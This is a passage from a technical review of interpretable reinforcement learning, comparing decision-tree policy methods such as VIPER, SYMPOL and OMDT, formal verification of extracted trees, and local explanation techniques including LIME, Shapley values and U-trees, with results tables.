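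In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) avoid the jumps with soft tests. Each test sends a state x down one branch with weight

$$\mu(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\beta\cdot x-\varphi)}}$$

and down the other with weight 1 − μ(x). Here β contains a weight for each feature, φ is the threshold and α sets how sharp the test is. After training, they convert the soft tree into a readable one by keeping only the most heavily weighted feature in each test and one action in each leaf.

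The conversion can sharply reduce the tree's return. On cart-pole the return fell only from 500 to 499.5, but on LunarLander it fell from 97.9 to −88. The converted trees still beat trees fitted to recordings of the best policy, which scored 66.3 on cart-pole and −280.9 on LunarLander. However, those fitted trees used simple cloning, a weaker baseline than DAgger or VIPER.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2025) describes SYMPOL, which keeps the policy as an ordinary tree with hard tests throughout training, so no conversion is needed. When the algorithm calculates how to adjust the parameters, it ignores the rounding that makes the tests hard, which gives it a usable but inexact direction. A neural network estimates state values during training, but the finished policy does not need it.

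Changing a test near the top of a tree redirects many states at once, which also changes the data for the next update. Marton and colleagues therefore collect more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. Removing this or any of the other stabilising measures they tested lowered the average return. The table shows their results on control tasks, where higher is better.

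| Task | SYMPOL | Copied tree, up to 5 levels | Copied tree, up to 8 levels | Converted soft tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −80 | −97 | −75 | −205 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −197 | −150 | −221 | 241 |
| Mountain car, continuous actions | 94 | 97 | 96 | −10 | 95 |
| Pendulum, continuous actions | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −1,343 | −191 |

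SYMPOL does much better than copying on LunarLander and the pendulum, but little or no better elsewhere. Its LunarLander tree is still far worse than the network. Its trees averaged about 50 nodes, or roughly 25 tests, which is more than the 15 that Craven and Shavlik allowed. The copied trees came from a simplified version of VIPER, which Marton and colleagues found to perform about as well as the full method when trees are small.

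A directly trained tree has no separate teacher, so fidelity is no longer a concern. Marton and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze in which the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal that is always in the same corner. SYMPOL solved the maze, but its tree had no test for the goal. The agent followed the wall and avoided lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as the tree had suggested it would. They retrained it with random positions, and with the new tree the agent could recognise the goal and walk to it.

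### Exact optimisation with known dynamics

If the analyst knows every transition probability and reward, she can search for the best tree without any trial and error. *OMDT*, a method that Vos and Verwer (2023) introduced in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, writes the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and general-purpose software can solve it. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The program is then

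$$\max \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}P(s\mid s',a)\,x(s',a),\qquad x(s,a)\le\frac{\pi(s,a)}{1-\gamma}$$

The equation requires the agent to leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there, after discounting. In the inequality, π(s, a) is 1 if the tree chooses action a in state s and 0 otherwise, so the agent can take only the actions the tree chooses. Further constraints make π follow a tree of limited size. The program accounts for the feedback exactly because it calculates how often the agent would visit each state under each candidate tree.

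Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 tasks, allowing three levels of tests and two hours of computation. They gave VIPER an optimal teacher with exact Q-values, so its failures were not due to a bad teacher. OMDT's trees were better on eight tasks, equal on three and worse on two. On seven tasks, OMDT also proved that no better tree of that size exists. The table shows the four largest differences on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an unrestricted optimal one scores 1.

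| Task | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a 12 × 12 frozen lake with holes | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Choosing actions by an exclusive-or rule | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger catching an antelope on a grid | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 0.80 | 0.43 |

On the frozen lake, VIPER used some of its few leaves to copy the teacher's moves on the right-hand side of the map, which the teacher often crosses but the small tree never reaches. It then had too few leaves to avoid the holes on the left. OMDT did not follow the teacher's route and used its leaves on the states it would visit itself.

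OMDT ran out of time on tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states after removing the unreachable ones. The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the program. The method also needs a complete table of the problem's dynamics, which few real problems have.

Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) try to extend the approach in *SPOT*, which alternates between evaluating the current tree and finding the tree that most improves on it one step ahead. They tested it on tasks with up to 7,958 states. After an hour, it beat OMDT on five of nine tasks and lost on four. When they started it from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it won on five, tied on one and lost on three. One of those wins was reported as a 506% gain, but the score rose from 0.0005 to 0.0029 on a scale where an optimal policy scores about 1.

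SPOT also lacks some of OMDT's appeal. In theory, it weights each state by how often the current tree visits it, but in the experiments Xiong and colleagues weighted all states equally for simplicity. An improvement in a state the tree never reaches therefore counted as much as one in a state it visits constantly. The proof that SPOT finds the best policy assumes that some permitted tree can represent an optimal policy, so it does not cover misspecified cases like the frozen lake.

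### When to prefer imitation

Kohler and colleagues advise researchers to concentrate on imitation or on trees of fixed structure, and to stop trying to overcome partial observability. This advice allows for the successes of SYMPOL, differentiable trees and OMDT, which all fix the shape or depth of the tree in advance. The negative results concern algorithms that learn by trial and error how many tests to make.

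On the frozen lake, a much better small tree exists than the one VIPER found with a perfect teacher, which is a good argument against relying on imitation alone. But training directly on reward may not find that tree either. Vos and Verwer (2024) trained trees with DTPO, a policy gradient method that refits the whole tree after every batch of experience. With up to 16 leaves, the DTPO tree crossed the lake in about 15% of episodes, compared with 62% for VIPER's.

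DTPO had the higher average return on seven of the 17 tasks in that comparison, and VIPER on the other ten. Most of DTPO's clear wins came where VIPER's teacher had learned a bad policy. In a three-dimensional navigation task, for example, the teacher and VIPER's tree both scored 0, while DTPO scored 49. Tic-tac-toe is the best evidence for training on reward, because VIPER's tree scored only 0.67 even though its teacher scored 0.98, while DTPO's tree scored 0.86. Each task was repeated only three times, so the smaller differences mean little.

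Imitation is therefore a sensible first attempt for an analyst who already has a good network and a simulator. She can also train a tree directly on reward and keep whichever tree achieves the higher reward. If the network is bad, copying it is of little use. If the task is small and she knows its dynamics, exact optimisation can find a better tree than either method, and sometimes prove that it is the best.

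She can also combine the two approaches. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) start from tree rules taken from a trained policy and simplify them step by step. After each candidate edit, they run the policy again and measure its return and readability. An edit that sent the traveller by the road instead of the bridge would do well on this test.

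## What a surrogate can show about the original agent

An analyst who keeps the network in control, instead of replacing it with a tree, needs conclusions about the tree to hold for the network too. She may want a guarantee that the network will never do something dangerous, the reasons for one of its actions, or a prediction of what it will do next.

### What VIPER's proofs cover

The most complete proof by Bastani and colleagues concerns a toy version of Pong with no opponent. A ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle 8 units long across the bottom. The game ends if the ball gets past the paddle. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree from a network that plays this game. In ordinary test games, both the network and the tree lasted the maximum of 250 steps.

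To prove that the tree never loses, they needed to examine only one bounce. If a ball that starts in the top half of the screen always returns there, the same argument covers every later bounce. They assumed no friction, perfectly elastic collisions and a vertical speed of at least 1 unit per step, so a bounce takes at most 40 steps. The tree and the physics both follow linear formulas within each region of the state space, so the claim reduces to a large set of linear inequalities. They then used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions, to look for a starting state from which the ball does not return. If no such state exists, the claim is true.

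Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues tried two repairs. The first added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree had failed. The second kept the tree but lengthened the paddle to 9 units, so the proof applies to a slightly easier game. After either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that no counterexample remained.

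Their other checks cover different properties and make different assumptions.

| Property | Tree | Assumptions | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong: the ball never gets past the paddle | 31 nodes before the repair | No friction, elastic collisions, a minimum vertical speed | Unlimited |
| Cart-pole: the pole stays close to upright | 3 nodes | A linear approximation of the physics; all four state numbers start within 0.05 of zero | The first 10 steps |
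| Cart-pole: the system settles at the centre with the pole upright | 3 nodes, with a linear formula in each leaf | A polynomial approximation of the physics; all four numbers start within 0.03 of zero | Unlimited |
| Atari Pong: small changes to the state do not change the action | 769 nodes | None about the physics | One decision in each of five states |

The ten-step guarantee is weak unless the permitted lean is very small, because a pole that starts nearly upright takes time to fall. In Green and Sheppard's cart-pole tests, reported in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, even random pushes typically kept the pole up for about 21 steps.

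The proof that cart-pole settles has no bearing on the original network. That network earned the maximum reward without being stable in this sense, and so did the tree that copied it. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained a tree to copy a different teacher, a planning method from control theory that uses a model of the physics, and the proof applies to that tree.

### When a guarantee carries over to the network

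A proof about a tree protects a system if the tree is in control and the real system behaves as the proof assumes. Bastani and colleagues propose to put VIPER's tree in control. Bewley instead reads their proofs as claims about the original network and doubts that they are valid, because the tree learned from its own state distribution and not the network's. That objection would be fair if someone applied the proofs to the network. Bastani and colleagues also report that the network did not have the fault that Z3 found in the toy Pong tree, and that they had no way of knowing whether it had others. The network may therefore have faults that the repaired tree lacks.

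For a proof that the tree never does something to hold for the network too, the two policies must agree in every state that the tree can reach from any permitted start. They can differ in other states, because the network will pass through the same states as the tree and never leave those that the proof covers.

To prove such agreement, an analyst has to verify the network itself, but only for one decision at a time, not a whole bounce. Bastani and colleagues' timings give an idea of how hard this was in 2018. They computed how far each of five Atari Pong states could change before the tree's action changed, which took under three seconds per state. They then used Reluplex, a leading verification tool of the time, to do the same for a neural network. Four states took between 12 and 649 seconds, and Reluplex had not finished the fifth after an hour.

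If exact agreement is too much to prove, a low rate of disagreement gives a weaker guarantee. As before, let q be the probability that the tree and the network disagree at least once in an episode, and ε their average rate of disagreement per step. The network can fail only if the tree also fails or the two disagree somewhere. Therefore

$$P(\text{network fails}) \;\le\; P(\text{tree fails}) + q \;\le\; P(\text{tree fails}) + T\varepsilon$$

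If the analyst has proved that the tree never fails, and wants to guarantee that the network loses at most 1% of toy Pong games of 250 steps, the disagreement rate ε must be at most 0.01/250, or one disagreement in 25,000 steps. With a fidelity of 99%, the bound Tε is 250 × 0.01 = 2.5, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

Counting whole games is more efficient. If the two policies agree throughout 299 randomly chosen games, the analyst can be 95% confident that q is below 1%. But she could bound the network's loss rate just as tightly without a tree, by watching the network play 299 games and lose none. The proof helps when letting the network play would be dangerous. Because q is the same whichever policy is in control, the proven tree can play all 299 games while the analyst records what the network would have done. However, a small tree would have to match the network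 about 75,000 times in a row.

This method also lacks the main benefit of a proof, which is covering rare starting states. The toy Pong tree had played perfectly in tests before Z3 found the starting state from which the tree could lose.

A surrogate rarely matches a network's continuous actions exactly, so a proof about the surrogate must leave a safety margin if it is to cover the network too. Suppose the difference between their actions moves the next state by at most 0.001, and each step under the network multiplies any existing gap between their paths by at most 1.1. After ten steps, the paths are at most 0.016 apart, so a proof with a margin of 0.02 would also hold for the network. After 100 steps, the limit is about 138, which is too large for any practical margin.

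### Explaining one action by altering the state

An analyst who wants to know why the network took one action can use a local surrogate, which only has to be accurate near one state. *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025) applies LIME to an agent that manages a radar. LIME fits a linear formula to the network's outputs for altered copies of the state. The altered values come from normal distributions that match the states the agent met in operation, so each value is plausible on its own.

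Altering an input's features separately can produce an impossible combination, such as a tic-tac-toe board with six Os and one X. *Position* (2026), a paper on causality in explainable AI, points out that LIME's surrogate can then capture the model's arbitrary behaviour on such inputs.

Classifiers have this problem too, but it is worse for policies because they avoid many physically possible states. A good cart-pole network rarely lets the pole lean ten degrees, so we may learn little from its output there about how it balances the pole in normal operation.

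Some methods alter states without fitting a surrogate. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) starts from a state and makes one small change at a time. It searches for all connected states in which the policy takes the same action, and for the smallest changes that lead to a different action. Its results are exact because it queries the policy itself.

In one of their tests, a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drop them at a destination. When a well-trained taxi stood next to its passenger, only three states in the search led to the same pick-up action, and they differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action. In another state, where the trained taxi had to drive south, the region of states leading to the same action contained 125 states. A half-trained taxi drove the wrong way there, and its region contained only one state. A small region can therefore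 result from either a precise policy or a poorly learned one, and readers need to know the right action to tell which.

Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that the altered states may be unreachable from the state being explained. For example, a waiting passenger does not jump from one corner of the map to another. This is less of a problem than an impossible board would be, because other episodes start with the passenger waiting in that other corner, so training probably included that state.

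### Shapley values and the choice of what to hide

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide a result among the players who produced it. Imagine the players joining one at a time, and record how much the result changes when each joins. A player's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]$$

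Here F is the set of n players, C is the group that joined before player i, and v(C) is the result that group C achieves. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties form a majority, so each party has a Shapley value of one third.

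When the method explains a policy, the players are the features of the state and the result is the probability of the chosen action. The analyst must estimate what the policy would do given only some of the features. The *marginal* approach fills in the missing features with values from other visited states, whether or not those values fit the known ones. The *conditional* approach averages the policy's action probabilities over the visited states that share the known values.

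Beechey and colleagues illustrate the choice with a car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. The table shows both approaches applied to the right turn at the first junction, assuming that the car obeys the arrow and ignores the distance.

| Visible features | Chance of turning right, marginal | Chance of turning right, conditional |
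|---|---|---|
| Arrow and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Arrow only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Credit for the arrow** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Credit for the distance** | 0 | 0.25 |

The marginal approach correctly gives the distance no credit, but it has to test the car on a sign that points left and reads 10 miles, which does not exist on this route. A rule that reads only the arrow handles such a sign well, but a neural network might do anything. The conditional approach uses only real signs, but it gives the distance as much credit as the arrow because either alone predicts the turn. It would also give credit to a brake light that merely records the driver's last action.

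Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional approach because the response to an impossible state has no clear meaning. They warn that Shapley values do not reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning. They also prove that a feature's conditional credit for an action always averages zero over all the states the policy visits. The arrow's credit for turning right, for instance, is 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second.

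Qian and colleagues, whose ReShap method also takes the conditional approach, avoid this cancellation by averaging the absolute value of each feature's credit. They do not use the Shapley values to fit their surrogates, so the surrogates' scores do not show whether the Shapley values are right. In their Atari games, the credit goes to the 16 unnamed numbers that represent the screen, which are hard to interpret. LunarLander is easier to interpret because its features are physical quantities such as speed and angle.

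Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one neural network to predict what the policy would do with some features hidden and another to predict the Shapley values. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error against the exact values fell below 0.01. In the largest version, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training converged reliably, but nobody could compute the exact values for comparison. The analyst is also using two opaque networks to explain a third, and errors in the network that predicts the policy's behavior affect the one that predicts the Shapley values.

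### The later consequences of an action

A more basic limitation is that a local surrogate can attribute an action to the correct features without showing why the action helps. In MountainCar, it might show that a push away from the goal depends on the car's position and speed, but not that the push leads to a high return by building momentum for the climb.

Beechey and colleagues address part of this by calculating separate Shapley values for the return. They hide features only in the state they want to explain, let the policy act normally everywhere else, and measure how the expected return changes. At the first junction, left and right lead to the goal by routes of equal length, so the arrow gets credit for the car's choice of turn but not for the return. At the second junction, a correct turn is worth 9 points and a wrong one −1. If the car obeys the arrow when it is visible and guesses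 when it is hidden, hiding it lowers the expected return from 9 to 4, and the arrow gets credit for all 5 points.

Explaining an agent's return is different from explaining a prediction of that return, and some earlier work applied Shapley values only to the prediction. Suppose a tic-tac-toe player must block a row to avoid losing, and both sides otherwise play perfectly. Every position the player reaches leads to a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and no square gets any credit. When Beechey and colleagues explained the actual return, the opponent's two squares in the threatened row got the most credit, because a player who could not see them might fail to block.

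Even these values reduce the future to a single number, without describing what happens on the way. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) tracks the credit given to each feature over time as a network controls an industrial compressed-air system. The resulting curves show when each feature matters, but they explain each action separately and do not show which later event an earlier action was meant to bring about.

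Other methods describe the expected future directly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers several that explain an action by the states it is likely to lead to, the probability of reaching a goal, or a comparison with the expected results of a different action.

### Trees of possible futures

Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, build a tree whose branches are possible sequences of actions. An analyst might build one as follows:

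1. She places 1,000 copies of the current state in a simulator and applies the network's action to all of them.
2. Chance events lead the copies to different next states. She queries the network in each state and groups the copies by its chosen action.
3. Each group becomes a node, which records the action, the share of copies that reached it, an estimate of the expected return and some example states.
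4. She advances each group by one step and repeats the process up to a chosen depth.

A path through the tree might be "scan, scan again, clean the computer", with a probability of 30%. Unlike LIME, the method covers only states that can follow from the current one. But it needs a good simulator, because errors in the simulated environment cause errors in the forecast.

Two simplifications keep the tree readable. The first merges copies that take a rare action into the more common group whose action loses the least Q-value. Those copies then take the group's action instead of the network's, so the forecast departs from what the network would do. The second stops expanding small groups. Mern and colleagues usually required at least 250 copies out of 1,000, so they did not expand a branch with a probability below 25%. Such a tree can show what the network will usually do, but it is poorly suited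 to revealing a dangerous sequence that happens once in a hundred runs.

Their tests measured return. In a grid world where moves went as intended 90% of the time, they followed each tree to its end and let the original policy finish the episode. On average, the return was 4.4% lower than the original policy's. When moves always succeeded, there was no difference. In a second task, a network chose the order in which to start vaccination programmes in several cities during an epidemic. The network scored −149.8, the trees −152.2 and a LIME surrogate −184.2.

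These results do little to show whether the probabilities are right. When a tree acts as a policy, the original network still chooses among the actions that the tree allows at each step, so a tree could give the wrong probability for every branch and still earn a good return. The LIME surrogate probably had no such help from the original model. A direct test would be to run the network 1,000 more times from the same state and count how often each sequence occurs. A sequence to which the tree gives a probability of 30% should occur in roughly 260 to 340 of those runs, allowing for chance in both the original and new runs.

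The trees made the policies easier to describe. The vaccination tree showed that the network favoured cities with many people still susceptible, where a vaccine had time to help, over the most heavily infected ones. A second tree, for a network that defends computers against an attacker, showed that the network repeatedly scanned one part of the system and cleaned only after a scan had detected malware. Mern and colleagues offered this second tree as an illustration and did not report testing it.

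### Predicting the return with linear model U-trees

A *linear model U-tree*, which Liu, Schulte and colleagues introduced in 2018, predicts the return from each action. It has a separate tree for every action, and each leaf contains a linear formula for that action's Q-value. The policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. A reader can therefore see both the chosen action and how much better it is expected to be than the alternatives.

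Green and Sheppard trained two networks on each of three tasks and copied both into U-trees. They called a network more robust if it kept performing well when they added more random noise to its Q-values. The ranges in the table cover four versions of the trees, with different kinds of pruning.

| Task and network | Median error in Q-values | Return of the trees | Return of the network | Return of random actions |
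|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, less robust | 1.1 to 3.3 | 15 to 19 | 500 | 21 |
| Cart-pole, more robust | 1.3 to 1.6 | 54 to 75 | 500 | 21 |
| Mountain car, less robust | 131 to 158 | −200 | −147 | −200 |
| Mountain car, more robust | 462 to 497 | −155 to −153 | −141 | −200 |
| Acrobat, less robust | 25 to 26 | −397 to −306 | −78 | −500 |
| Acrobat, more robust | 21 to 22 | −352 to −247 | −75 | −500 |

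The error in the Q-values is a poor guide to how the trees behave. On cart-pole, the tree with the smallest error kept the pole up for only 15 steps, fewer than random pushes did. Q-values can be as high as 100 with the discount factor of 0.99 that Green and Sheppard used, but when the pole is nearly upright, the values of the two pushes may differ by less than 1.1. An error of 1.1 can then reverse their order.

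On mountain car, the trees with the larger errors played almost as well as their network. With a reward of −1 per step and the same discount factor, every true Q-value lies between −100 and 0. The typical gap between the trees' Q-values and the network's was more than 400 points, so the network, the trees or both must have been predicting returns that no policy could produce. The trees could still play well because only the order of the Q-values affects the action, but the numbers in their leaves are not reliable forecasts of return.

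A tree that plays badly may still reveal a weakness in the original network that the network's own score doesn't show. Both cart-pole networks scored 500, yet the trees copied from the more robust one lasted about three to five times as long as those copied from the other. Green and Sheppard suggest that the trees lead into states for which the less robust network never learned a reliable policy, and they propose training the network further on those states. However, the evidence covers only two networks per task, and on Acrobat the less robust network produced the better trees in one of the four versions.
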